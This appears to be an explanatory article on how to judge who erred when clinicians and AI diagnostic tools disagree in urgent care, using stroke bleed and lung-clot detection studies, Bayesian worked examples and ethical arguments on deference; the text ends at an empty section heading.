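# When clinicians and AI systems disagree in urgent care: deciding who erred

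## What counts as an error when a clinician and an AI system disagree?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) software to read scans, watch for patients who are getting worse and suggest treatments. The clinician in charge usually makes the final decision. The clinician and the software disagree when the software's output differs from the clinician's own reading of the case or from what the clinician was about to do. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, define disagreement in nearly the same way and add that using the term does not make the software an agent. In urgent care, somebody has to act within minutes or hours, often before anyone can establish which answer was correct. If the patient then comes to harm, relatives, hospitals and courts want to know who made the error, but they may mean quite different things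 by "error".

### The stroke case

Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and a clot-dissolving drug can restore the flow. Other strokes are bleeds, which the same drug can make disastrous. The two can look alike at the bedside, so the *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran et al., 2026) recommends a CT or MRI scan to exclude bleeding, and then the drug (tenecteplase or alteplase) as quickly as is safe within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms. It warns that delay is potentially harmful too, because brain tissue dies while the artery stays blocked.

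Suppose a patient with a suspected stroke arrives within that window. An AI tool flags a bleed on the CT scan, but the radiologist sees none. The stroke team could follow the radiologist and give the drug, and the patient could then bleed into the brain. Or the team could follow the AI tool and withhold the drug, and the patient could survive with a lasting disability.

The patient's outcome doesn't show whether the radiologist or the software was wrong. A patient who bleeds after getting a clot-dissolving drug may have had a correctly read scan, because these drugs sometimes cause bleeding in a brain that had none before, and Prabhakaran et al. tell hospitals to be ready for it. If a patient never got the drug and is left disabled, there may still have been a small bleed, in which case the software's flag and the decision to withhold the drug were both correct.

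### Four senses of error

A *wrong answer* is one that does not match the patient's true condition, whatever the reasons for giving it. A radiologist who reports no bleeding when there is blood on the scan has given a wrong answer. That alone does not show that the radiologist read the scan poorly or that the patient was harmed. The blood may have been so faint that most competent radiologists would have missed it.

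An *unreasonable decision* is a choice that a competent person would not have made with the same information and time. For example, a radiologist might dismiss an AI tool's flag without looking at the marked area because the tool has already raised three false alarms that morning. Even if the scan is clean, the drug works and the patient goes home, the decision was unreasonable, though probably nobody will ever complain about it.

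*Causal contribution* is how much a decision affected whether the harm occurred. It can be large even when nobody did anything wrong, as when the scan is clean, the team follows the guideline, and the drug causes a fatal bleed. It can also be zero when somebody behaved badly. A team that carelessly withholds the drug contributes nothing to the patient's disability if the drug would not have dissolved the clot.

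*Fault* is a failure to meet a duty, for which a person or organisation may have to answer. A hospital that installs the tool and never tells its night staff what a flag means may be at fault before the first patient arrives, with no wrong answer and no harm yet in sight. Nor does every unreasonable decision carry fault. A radiologist in the first minutes of a sudden illness may make a choice that no competent colleague would make, and many people would not hold it against them. (Which duties the law actually imposes is a separate matter.)

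Different professions use "error" for different items on this list. *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare* (Terranova, Cestonaro and colleagues, 2024) describes how expert witnesses assess a malpractice claim. They establish the harm, look for an error, and then ask whether the error caused the harm. They define an error as a departure from the standard of care, which makes it an unreasonable decision. Accuracy studies define error differently. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three bleed detectors on scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. It counted a miss whenever a reader or a tool failed to report a bleed that expert review later confirmed, however hard the bleed was to see. An expert witness could clear a radiologist whom such a study had marked wrong, without contradicting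 the study.

### Overrides and deference

A clinician who sees the AI's output and disagrees with it can override it by acting against it, or defer to it by giving up their own view and acting on the output. For a yes-or-no question, this gives four possibilities, because the clinician can override or defer and the AI can be right or wrong.

| | Clinician right, AI wrong | AI right, clinician wrong |
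|---|---|---|
| **Clinician's view prevails** | Sound override: no bleed, and the patient gets the drug | Mistaken override: a bleed, and the patient gets the drug |
| **AI's output prevails** | Mistaken deference: no bleed, and the patient goes without the drug | Sound deference: a bleed, and the patient goes without the drug |

Researchers use different names for the same errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, calls wrongly deferring to the AI a "false conflict" error and wrongly overriding it a "true conflict" error.

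*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web-based experiment with dermatologists, gives an idea of how unevenly decisions can fall into the grid. In 1,384 decisions, the dermatologist started with the wrong answer and the AI had the right one. The dermatologist switched in 139 of these (10%) and mistakenly overrode the AI in the other 1,245. In another 569 decisions, the dermatologist started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. The dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of these and mistakenly deferred to the AI in 82. No patient was waiting, so the ratio of mistaken overrides to mistaken deferences may not be the same for a stroke team at night.

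To place a case in the grid, a reviewer has to know what the clinician thought before seeing the output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the related point that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision matches the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians saw suggested diagnoses on screen as they talked to the patient. When the suggestion was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations. In a comparison group, where the software produced suggestions but hid them, physicians still reached the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47. Many of the physicians who saw the wrong suggestion would apparently have made the same error without it, so counting every match as deference would probably overstate the software's influence. The difference between the groups was small enough to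 be chance.

The grid also leaves out cases where the clinician and the software agree on a wrong answer. Rosenbacke calls this "false confirmation". It accounted for more than two thirds of all errors in an experiment in which eleven physicians made 330 diagnoses of recurrent ear infection in children. The experiment was small, but a hospital that reviews only disagreements should expect to miss these errors.

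### Scan readings and treatment choices

If a radiologist and the software give different answers to the yes-or-no question "Is there a bleed on this scan?", exactly one of them is wrong, provided both are answering the same question. But a reader can answer it correctly and still miss a bleed. The 176 scans with bleeds in the Stockholm study contained 256 separate findings, and Järlevi and colleagues scored a reader as correct for detecting at least one bleed per scan, so a radiologist who found one and overlooked another counted as right.

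Errors are harder to define for treatment than for diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old who comes to the emergency department short of breath, with a small clot in a lung artery, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinner, while the physician prefers close monitoring without the drug. Guidelines give no clear answer for such patients, and a shorter course of treatment with a lower bleeding risk is also possible. If that option would have served the patient best, both the physician and the system chose badly. If the evidence is as mixed as it seems, both choices are defensible, and a bad outcome from either would not show that it was an error. Pozzi and colleagues therefore think that "accuracy" suits a diagnosis better than a treatment recommendation.

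A clinician and an AI system can disagree for several reasons. The clinician may have evidence that the system lacks, such as how the patient looks and what the patient fears. The two may weigh the same evidence differently. Or they may differ over which risk matters more. Full-dose treatment lowers the risk from clots but carries a higher risk of bleeding than monitoring does, and a scan can't show which risk the patient would rather avoid.

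The stroke case raises both kinds of question. Whether the scan shows blood is a factual question with one right answer. The team must also decide whether to give the drug while the radiologist and the tool disagree and time is short, and it can make that decision well even if it is wrong about the blood.

### Kinds of system, and how to measure them

The tool in the stroke case is a scan flag, which looks for one finding and warns the radiologist. The product studied in *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* can send its warning within one or two minutes of the scan. Deterioration alerts use vital signs and blood results to estimate the chance that a patient will collapse or develop a severe infection in the coming hours. These alerts are hard to judge because if the staff respond and the patient stays well, either the alert was false or the response worked. Treatment recommenders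 propose an action, like the imaginary system in the lung case. Language models answer questions in free text, and a single answer may contain a diagnosis, a reason and a dose, any of which can be wrong while the others are right.

Four measures describe how often a yes-or-no tool gives wrong answers. Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it does not flag. Both take as given whether there is a bleed, but the stroke team knows only the tool's output. The team therefore needs the false discovery rate, which is the share of positive results that are wrong, and the false omission rate, which is the share of negative results that are wrong.

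The figures below come from the 3,902 scans that Järlevi and colleagues analysed, of which 4.5% showed a bleed. The last two columns are calculated from their counts. The on-call radiologist was typically a trainee, and a board-certified colleague reread each scan within a few days. Two of the three vendors asked to stay anonymous.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | False discovery rate | False omission rate |
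|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call radiologist | 86.4% | 99.4% | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Second radiologist | 95.5% | 99.5% | 9.2% | 0.2% |
| Aidoc | 90.3% | 99.0% | 19.7% | 0.5% |
| Tool A | 61.4% | 97.2% | 49.3% | 1.8% |
| Tool B | 63.6% | 97.5% | 45.6% | 1.7% |

About half of Tool A's flags were wrong, even though its specificity was 97.2%. It wrongly flagged 2.8% of the 3,726 scans without a bleed, producing 105 false flags, almost as many as the 108 bleeds it found. At the same specificity, a smaller share of flags is false where bleeds are more common. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* covers 495 scans taken after doctors had tried to remove a patient's clot through a catheter, and 40% of those scans showed bleeding. The AI system there had a specificity of only 84.6%, far below Aidoc's in Stockholm, but its false discovery rate, 19.6%, was practically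 the same as Aidoc's. A tool's false discovery rate therefore depends on the patients it is used on. The rate is also an average over all flags, including the many that the radiologist agrees with, so it does not give the chance that a *disputed* flag is wrong.

All these numbers depend on how a study decides what was true. Järlevi and colleagues counted 3,517 scans as clean because both radiologists and all three tools had classified them as negative, and nobody rechecked the images. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study of 9,954 scans that treated the AI result and the radiology report as correct whenever they agreed, and sent only the 447 conflicting scans to neuroradiologists. Both methods count a scan as clean if the radiologists and the AI all missed a bleed.

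### What an "AI error" can mean

Software can give a wrong answer that contributes to harm, but it cannot be at fault. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue that responsibility requires an agent who is aware of deciding and can answer for the result, and that AI systems lack this awareness. They conclude that the duties fall on the people who build, sell and use the system. In practice, this philosophical argument means that establishing that the AI was wrong is the first step in an inquiry into what people did.

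A missed diagnosis can have many causes when a clinician uses AI software. Suppose the software looks for malformations in the band of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, and a patient with such a malformation leaves without a diagnosis. The scanner or the image-processing program may have malfunctioned. Rescaling the image to match a standard brain may have hidden the abnormality. The researchers who built the software may have left the relevant feature out of their model, or trained a neural network on data in which that pattern never appeared. Or the software may have been right, and the clinician rejected its result.

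For a false flag in the stroke case, an investigator can start with the tool's design. Of the 110 places that Tool A wrongly marked in Stockholm, 85 were normal structures, either the membrane between the halves of the brain or the large veins beside it. Tool B made that mistake only 7 times, so the weakness was in Tool A and was avoidable. The investigator can then check the alert setting, which is the score needed to trigger a flag. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. Järlevi and colleagues left all three tools at the vendors' default, and a hospital that does the same has accepted the vendor's trade-off.

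Errors in training data can be hard to tell apart from errors in deployment. In the scans taken after clot removal, most false flags arose where dark, dead tissue lay next to tissue of normal or slightly raised density. Perhaps the developers should have trained the system on more scans of that kind, or perhaps the hospital should not rely on it for such patients. Terranova and colleagues would hold those who trained or programmed the system responsible for a bad recommendation, possibly together with the organisation that bought it, and would hold the physician or the hospital responsible for misreading its output. These false flags could be treated as either a bad recommendation or a misreading.

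Some wrong answers don't result from any failure. Aidoc, the best of the three tools, raised 39 false flags in 3,902 scans at its ordinary setting. A hospital that buys a detector with 99% specificity accepts that it will wrongly flag about 1% of scans without the condition, and the flag in the stroke case may be one of these.

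## When the two disagree, which is more often right?

When the tool flags a scan and the radiologist calls it clean, the chance of a bleed depends on the sensitivity and specificity of both and on the prevalence, which is the share of scanned patients who have a bleed.

### Working out the chance of a bleed

Imagine 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have a bleed. The AI tool has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the radiologist has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Assume for now that the two err independently, so that the bleeds the radiologist misses are no harder for the tool than any others.

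Of the 1,000 patients with a bleed, the radiologist misses 100, and the tool flags 95 of those. Of the 9,000 patients without a bleed, the tool wrongly flags 900, and the radiologist correctly calls 882 of those clean. The tool alone therefore reports a bleed on 977 scans, and it is right about 95 of them, or 9.7%.

| | Patients with a bleed | Patients without | Chance of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
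| Both report a bleed | 855 | 18 | 97.9% |
| Only the AI tool reports a bleed | 95 | 882 | 9.7% |
| Only the radiologist reports a bleed | 45 | 162 | 21.7% |
| Neither reports a bleed | 5 | 7,938 | 0.1% |

In symbols, let *p* be the prevalence, *s* and *c* the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and *S* and *C* the radiologist's. The chance of a bleed when only the tool reports one is

p·s·(1 − S) / [p·s·(1 − S) + (1 − p)·(1 − c)·C]

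The numerator is the share of patients whose bleed only the tool catches. The denominator is that share plus the share of patients without a bleed whom the tool flags and the radiologist correctly clears. When the radiologist flags a bleed and the tool doesn't, the two swap places in the formula.

The tool is more sensitive than the radiologist, but when it flags a bleed and the radiologist sees none, the tool is wrong nine times in ten. Its sensitivity only helps with the 1,000 patients who have a bleed, while its false alarms come from the other 9,000. Before anyone looks at the scan, the odds of a bleed are 1 to 9. A flag from the tool multiplies them by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%), and a negative reading from the radiologist multiplies them by about 0.1 (10% divided by 98%). These nearly cancel, so the probability of a bleed is again roughly 10%.

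When only the radiologist reports a bleed, the chance that the patient has one is 21.7%, so a radiologist with 98% specificity is wrong in nearly four out of five of these conflicts. In both kinds of conflict, the report of no bleed is usually right, largely because most patients don't have one.

If two readers have read the same scans, the one with higher overall accuracy must win more of their disputes in total, because the scans on which both are right or both are wrong cancel out. In the example, the radiologist gives the right answer for 97.2% of patients and the tool for 90.5%, and the radiologist wins 927 of their 1,184 disputes, or 78%. But overall accuracy doesn't show which reader is more likely to be right in the kind of dispute a stroke team faces. The radiologist is right nine times in ten when rejecting the tool's flag, but only about one time in five when reporting a bleed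 that the tool did not flag.

The answer is very sensitive to some of the inputs and hardly moves with others. If the tool's sensitivity rises from 95% to 99%, the chance that a disputed flag is right goes from 9.7% to 10.1%. If its specificity rises from 90% to 99% instead, the chance jumps to 52%. Prevalence matters too. With the original figures, a disputed flag would be right 4.4% of the time where 4.5% of patients have a bleed, as in the Stockholm emergency hospital, and 39% of the time where 40% do. (Even a 9.7% chance of a bleed may be too high for giving a clot-dissolving drug, which depends on the action threshold, the probability at which the better choice changes.)

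### When both struggle with the same scans

The radiologist's and the tool's errors are rarely independent, because a faint bleed is hard for both to detect. Suppose the tool still catches 950 of the 1,000 bleeds but only 70 of the 100 that the radiologist misses. When the tool flags a bleed and the radiologist does not, the chance that the tool is right drops from 9.7% to 7.4%. The change is larger when the radiologist reports a bleed and the tool does not. To reach 950, the tool must now catch 880 of the 900 bleeds that the radiologist sees. That leaves only 20 that the radiologist alone finds, and the chance that the radiologist is right in these disagreements halves to 11%.

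Shared false alarms have the opposite effect. If calcium deposits tend to fool both readers, so that the tool also flags 90 of the radiologist's 180 false positives instead of 18, the additional 72 shared errors no longer count as disputes. If misses are still independent, the two chances would then be 10.5% and 33%.

The three bleed detectors in Stockholm offer a test of this, because the radiologists there read the scans without any AI output. The on-call radiologists missed 24 of the 176 bleeds. Tool B caught 64% of all the bleeds, so if its errors were independent of the radiologists' errors, it should have caught about 15 of those 24, but it caught three. Aidoc should have caught about 22 and caught 17. Järlevi and colleagues give conflicting counts for Tool A, three and six, but both are far below the expected 15. The bleeds that the radiologists missed were mainly very small, shallow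 collections of blood over the surface of the brain. Järlevi and colleagues describe the errors of AI and radiologists as often non-overlapping. Aidoc's result gives that some support, but Tool B's is evidence against it.

Their counts also allow an estimate of how often each side was right in a dispute, but only as a range, because they do not report how often a tool and a radiologist raised a false alarm on the same scan. When Aidoc flagged a scan that the on-call radiologist had called clean, there was a bleed 30% to 49% of the time. For Tool B the figure was 3% to 4%, whereas the formula with independent errors would have predicted 14%. Counting disputes in both directions, the on-call radiologists were right in 56% to 62% of those with Aidoc and 85% to 97% of those with Tool B. The radiologists and patients were the same in both comparisons, so it makes little sense to ask how often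 radiologists are right in disputes with AI without naming the product.

### Disputes over lung clots

Researchers have studied these disagreements most closely for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung, which doctors look for with a CT scan using contrast dye. Northwell Health, a New York hospital network, ran Aidoc's clot detector on 32,501 of these scans between September 2021 and February 2023. The results appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. The software and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of scans, and thoracic radiologists reviewed the rest. Iversen (2026) reports in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists in real-world study* that the reviewers sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of disagreements and with the AI in 11.3%.

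The reviewers usually sided with the radiologists in both kinds of disagreement, unlike in the invented example. They backed the radiologist 85.6% of the time when only the AI reported a clot and 89.8% of the time when only the radiologist did. Independent errors at low prevalence could still produce this result if the radiologists' specificity was high enough, since very few of the clots they reported would then be false.

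The same researchers had presented different numbers two years earlier. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey, 2024) covered their conference talk on what appear to be the same 32,501 scans. The radiologist was right in 545 (77%) of the 708 disputes and the AI in 163 (23%). When only the AI reported a clot, it was right 37% of the time, against 14.4% in the published version. Neither article explains the change. The rate at which radiologists agreed with positive AI results also rose, from 91.5% to 93.75%, which suggests that the researchers reclassified some of the reports as well as some of the clots. Because the AI's share of correct answers halved on apparently the same scans, the 88.7% should not be taken as precise.

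A Dutch academic hospital got nearly the opposite result with a clot detector from the same company. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed AI algorithm* (Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) compared the detector's output on 3,316 scans from 2018 to 2020 with the radiologists' reports from the time and found 95 disputes. The radiologists had missed 60 clots that the AI found and had reported 9 that were not there. The AI had missed 23 and reported 2 that were not there. (These add up to 94, so the published counts leave one dispute unexplained.) The AI was right in about 73% of the disputes, including 60 of the 62 in which it alone reported a clot.

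Some of the gap between 97% and 14% must come from differences between the hospitals. The AI raised only two false alarms among roughly 2,600 Dutch patients without a clot, a specificity of 99.9%. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same algorithm, by Cheikh et al., in which its specificity was 95.8%. Using that specificity and the study's other figures in the formula, a disputed flag would be right only about three times in ten. Also, the Dutch radiologists had no AI support for finding clots, while those at Northwell could see the AI result before they signed their reports.

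### Flags seen and flags never seen

If a radiologist sees a flag, looks again and finds the bleed, the dispute ends before anyone can count it. Only the flags that the radiologist examined and rejected remain on record as disputes. If the radiologist in the example reviews all 977 disputed flags, accepts 80 of the 95 correct ones and wrongly accepts 22 of the 882 false ones, 875 disputes remain, and the tool is right in 15 of them, or 1.7%. The tool is as accurate as before, but it looks worse because the radiologist accepted most of its correct flags, which removed them from the count.

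For the same reason, a flag that nobody opened should count for more than one that a radiologist considered and rejected. A radiologist who rejects a flag has taken a second look at the marked spot. If nobody opened the flag, the radiologist read the image without it, so the two readings are much closer to independent.

*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a health system that ran Aidoc on 111,674 urgent CT scans over two and a half years, looking for bleeds in the head, lung clots and broken bones in the neck. Another program read the radiologists' reports and emailed the quality team whenever the AI had given a high probability of a positive finding, the report was negative and nobody had viewed the AI result. This happened 46 times among the 12,412 scans that the AI had marked positive. A second review found that the radiologist had missed a real finding in 26 of the 46 cases (57%). In 85%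 of the cases, staff corrected the report and told the treating team within 24 hours after the report was first signed.

None of those 46 cases was an override, since nobody had seen the AI's output. They don't show how often radiologists are right when they deliberately reject a flag, because the workflow excluded those disputes.

At one French trauma centre, when an AI tool flagged a bleed that the radiology report did not, it was right more often against trainees than against senior radiologists. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues (2025) tested a bleed detector called qER on 682 head scans of injured patients. At night, trainees wrote preliminary reports without seeing the AI result. They missed three of 21 bleeds. The software caught two of those three but raised six false alarms on the night scans, so its disputed flags were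 right in two cases out of seven or eight. A senior radiologist signed the final reports with the AI result at hand. Those reports contained three errors across all 682 scans, and the software was right about each of them, but it was wrong on 57 scans that the final reports had right. Of the 47 bleeds that the software reported and the final reports did not, one was real.

The senior radiologists also had more experience than the trainees, so the AI output can't explain the whole difference. Still, a reviewer checking how often qER is right when the radiologist disagrees would find either 2% or over 25% at the same hospital, depending on which report they compared qER with.

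The patients in *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* are the closest to those in the stroke case, but doctors had already treated them and wanted to know whether blood thinners were safe. The neuroradiologists could open the AI result, but nobody recorded whether they did. Between 15% and 31% of the AI flags that contradicted a report were correct, based on the published totals. That range probably does not apply to patients before treatment, when bleeds are less common and the scans look different.

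| | Could the radiologist see the AI result? | AI-only findings that reviewers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Northwell lung clots, as Iversen reports | Yes | 14% |
| Mabit and colleagues, final reports | Yes | 2% (1 of 47) |
| *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* | Yes, but use unknown | 15% to 31% |
| *Cross-Check QA* | Yes, but nobody opened it | 57% (26 of 46) |
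| Mabit and colleagues, night reports | No | 2 of 7 or 8 |
| Järlevi and colleagues, Aidoc | No | 30% to 49% |
| Järlevi and colleagues, Tool B | No | 3% to 4% |
| Langius-Wiffen and colleagues | No | 97% (60 of 62) |

Disputed flags were generally right more often when the radiologist had not seen them, with Tool B the clear exception. A tool that misses what people miss and raises many false alarms will usually be wrong when it disagrees with a radiologist, even one who has not seen its flags.

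### What a falling rejection rate means

Radiologists reject AI flags less often after the first year of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers a large academic health system that introduced an AI lung-clot detector at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The data include 117,063 scans, some from before the software arrived. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI reported no clot, they overruled it in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

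Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider two explanations for the falling rate. Radiologists may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or they may have drifted into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. No expert panel reviewed the disputed scans, so the falling rate doesn't show which explanation is correct. To find out, someone would have to reread the scans where radiologists accepted the flag. A panel that reviews only disagreements would not see these scans. If automation bias were at work, more of the accepted flags would turn out to be false over the years.

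Radiologists also varied widely around this average. By the fifth year, the typical radiologist rejected almost none of the clots the AI flagged, while those who disagreed most often rejected about half. A rejection from a radiologist who rejects half the flags is weaker evidence against a clot than one from a radiologist who rarely rejects any, unless the first is unusually good at spotting false alarms.

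Many of these rejections may not have involved a second look either. The software showed an alert with a preview of the suspicious image, and it logged whether the radiologist moved the mouse over the preview. The typical radiologist did so for 32% of alerts. Radiologists who did this least (about 8% of alerts) and those who did it most (about 45%) both agreed with 81% of the clots the AI flagged. Agreement reached 91% among those in between. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the alerts, while the second checked them and found reasons to object. If so, radiologists with the same rejection rate can differ greatly in how much they check. The mouse log is a crude measure, though, because a radiologist can read an alert without moving the mouse over it.

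Without a panel to judge the disagreements, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had rejected a clot flagged by the AI, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on the second scan in 65% of cases, and both found one in 31%. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, both found none on the second scan in 54% of cases. These results are weak evidence of who was right the first time. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan, and the percentages for rejected flags are consistent with a group of only 26 people. Clots can also form between scans or dissolve with treatment. Even when the radiologist and the AI had agreed on a clot, they both found one on only 36% of the later scans.

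Williams, Gandomi and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Disparities in Diagnostic Discordance Between Radiologists and a Commercial AI Algorithm*, studied 29,492 scans at Northwell and found that disagreements became rarer there too, with the odds falling by about 8% each quarter. The odds were 65% higher for patients over 65 than for younger ones, and 25% higher for Black patients, after adjusting for age, setting and other factors. Williams and colleagues take these differences as evidence that the algorithm performs unequally across groups. They may be right, but a count of disagreements can't show this, because the radiologists could have made the extra errors. We would need to know how often each side was right in each group.

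### Disagreements that do not matter

Most disagreements in the studies above concern one serious condition. When software looks for many kinds of finding, disagreements become much more common and, on average, less important. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, had a program compare 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals with radiologists' signed reports. The program looked for findings missing from the reports, such as lung nodules, and found a possible omission in 5,289 cases (21%).

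A radiologist who worked for the vendor reviewed all of them and judged that 47 contained a clinically relevant missed finding, meaning one that could change the patient's treatment and cause harm if unreported. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the 47. They rejected seven because the finding was not clearly there, three because earlier images showed it was old and unchanged, and two because it did not matter. Of the 35, 25 were nodules or masses, six were small lung collapses and four were patches of dense lung.

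The AI may have been right in a larger share of disputes than the confirmed figure of under 1%. Some of the 5,289 cases were not disputes. In a sample of the reports, 18% used general phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the program could not match to a particular finding on the image. Other flags may have been correct but trivial, and the reviewer put those in the same category as false alarms. The vendor's radiologist also averaged about three seconds per case and had no earlier images to compare. Nobody rechecked the 5,242 cases that the radiologist dismissed, so the 35 confirmed findings are a minimum.

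The 1% may still be the more useful number for a hospital, because it describes the work of reviewing the flags. It has little value for an inquiry into one patient's missed nodule, because a disagreement that led to harm is by definition not typical of the 5,289.

### How researchers decide who was right

The reference standard is the method researchers use to decide what was true of the patient. For scans, it is usually adjudication, in which additional experts review the disputed images. These experts often know what the clinician and the AI each concluded. In both the Dutch clot study and the study of scans after stroke treatment, the reviewers could see the images, the original report and the AI output.

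A coloured mark over a faint grey spot may persuade a reviewer that the spot is a clot, which would favour the AI. Loyalty to a colleague, or reading the colleague's confident report first, could favour the radiologist. The risk of bias is greatest for small findings. Of the 60 clots that the Dutch radiologists had missed, 46 were in the smallest branches that the reviewers recorded. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues themselves note that readers often disagree about small clots and report too many of them. A stricter panel might have confirmed considerably fewer than 60 of the AI's 62 flags.

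Mabit and colleagues did better in this respect. Their two experts reread every scan without seeing the AI results and settled differences by discussion. But they had the existing radiology reports, so they were blind to only one side of the dispute. Later evidence can help when a panel is unsure. After stroke treatment, some bleeds that the AI or the radiologists missed were so subtle that reviewers could confirm them only because the bleeds grew or showed up on a later scan. Such evidence can show that an answer was wrong, but not that it was unreasonable.

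Some studies drop the hardest cases. Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, had three senior radiologists review 600 patients at three hospitals in Xinjiang and excluded any case in which the radiologists could not confidently agree whether there was a clot. The aim was a reliable reference standard, which is reasonable for comparing the software with a radiologist on clear cases. But a radiologist and an AI tool are likely to disagree on the same kind of scan that divides three senior radiologists. Accuracy figures from the remaining patients will probably be too high for both the radiologist and the tool, and using them in the formula will give a misleading answer for an ambiguous scan.

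Most of the numbers here come from studies that reviewed only the disagreements, which takes less work than rereading everything. In the Dutch clot study, nobody reread the 2,588 scans that both sides had called negative. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues point out that errors made by both sides would not have changed the comparison between them. That is correct for counting disagreements, but leaving out shared misses inflates both sensitivities, which becomes a problem when a hospital uses those figures elsewhere. In the earlier example with overlapping errors, the tool and the radiologist both missed 30 of the 1,000 bleeds. A study that never rechecked agreed negatives would count only 970 bleeds and report a sensitivity of 98% for the tool and 93% for the radiologist, instead of the true 95% and 90%.

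In the Stockholm study, both radiologists missed eight bleeds that were found only because at least one of the three tools flagged them. Tool B caught three of the eight. If it had been the only tool in the study, the other five scans would have been recorded as showing no bleed, and both the radiologists and Tool B would have been counted as correct.

### Newer software and language models

Most of the disputes described here arose on scans from before 2024, and software has improved since. As the worked example showed, a detector with fewer false alarms would be right in a much larger share of its disputes, but catching a few more bleeds would barely raise that share. A hospital that has updated its software since it last measured this share can't assume the old figure still holds.

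Language models are harder to fit into this scheme. A physician and a model can name different diagnoses and both be wrong, and someone must decide whether a loosely worded answer counts as a match. Overall scores also don't show who was right more often when the two disagreed. Suppose an emergency physician names the correct diagnosis in 70 of 100 real cases and a model does so in 80. The model might have been right in the same 70 cases and in ten more, in which case the physician was never right against the model. Or the model might have been right in 30 cases that the physician missed, and the physician in 20 that the model missed, in which case the physician was right in 40% of the disputes. To distinguish these patterns, a study has to report how many cases each side got right that the other missed, and whether the physician had already seen the model's answer.

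## How much weight should a clinician give to contrary AI advice?

A radiologist who knows how often an AI tool's disputed flags are right still has to decide whether a particular flag should change the report. Ethicists have proposed three general policies for such disagreements: deferring to the system, giving the clinician the final say, or having another physician decide. Pozzi and colleagues accept that each can be right in a particular disagreement, but they reject all three as general policies.

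### Deferring to the better source

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, compare deferring to an AI system with deferring to a more expert colleague. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the view of an expert in reading such scans, because the expert knows more and is more reliable. If an AI system knows more and is more reliable than the expert, the expert should adopt the system's view for the same reason. They call this an "epistemic obligation", meaning that it comes from the aim of getting the facts right and can give way to other considerations, such as what the patient wants.

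They assume a future system that has outgrown its "childhood diseases", such as results that other researchers can't reproduce, and that has more information than even an expert. They aren't telling doctors to obey current software. They also accept some reasons for not following such a system, for example that clinical skill may include know-how that nobody can encode in software. Their main conclusion is a warning that a physician who follows a deep neural network can't give the patient the reasons that a shared decision requires, because nobody can explain why the network produced a particular output.

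The assumption about information matters more than it may seem. Suppose a tool is better than the radiologist, with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity against the radiologist's 90% and 97%. If their errors are independent, then among the 10,000 patients in the earlier example, the tool flags about 270 scans that the radiologist does not, and 95 of these (35%) show a bleed. Always deferring to the tool would still be right more often than never deferring, because the tool is right in 62% of all disputes. But a radiologist who deferred on every one of those 270 flags would be wrong about most of them.

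The radiologist would do better to treat the flag as evidence and combine it with their own reading. Full deference makes sense only if that reading adds nothing, which might be true if the system already had everything the radiologist knows. A tool given only the image lacks some of that knowledge. Bjerring and Busch themselves cite an eye-scan system with an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists in the study. The gap shrank considerably once the clinicians had the patients' histories and notes.

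Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, are more guarded, and stress that using these algorithms involves trade-offs. In their main example, as Pozzi and colleagues describe it, a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. Without knowing how the algorithm reached its result, the dermatologist can't easily tell how much weight to give that result. Grote and Berens still think deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", because it probably learned from the opinions of several experts. That argument is decent for an ordinary lesion, where the output roughly represents a panel's opinion, but weaker for an unusual lesion that no panel has looked at.

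### The final say

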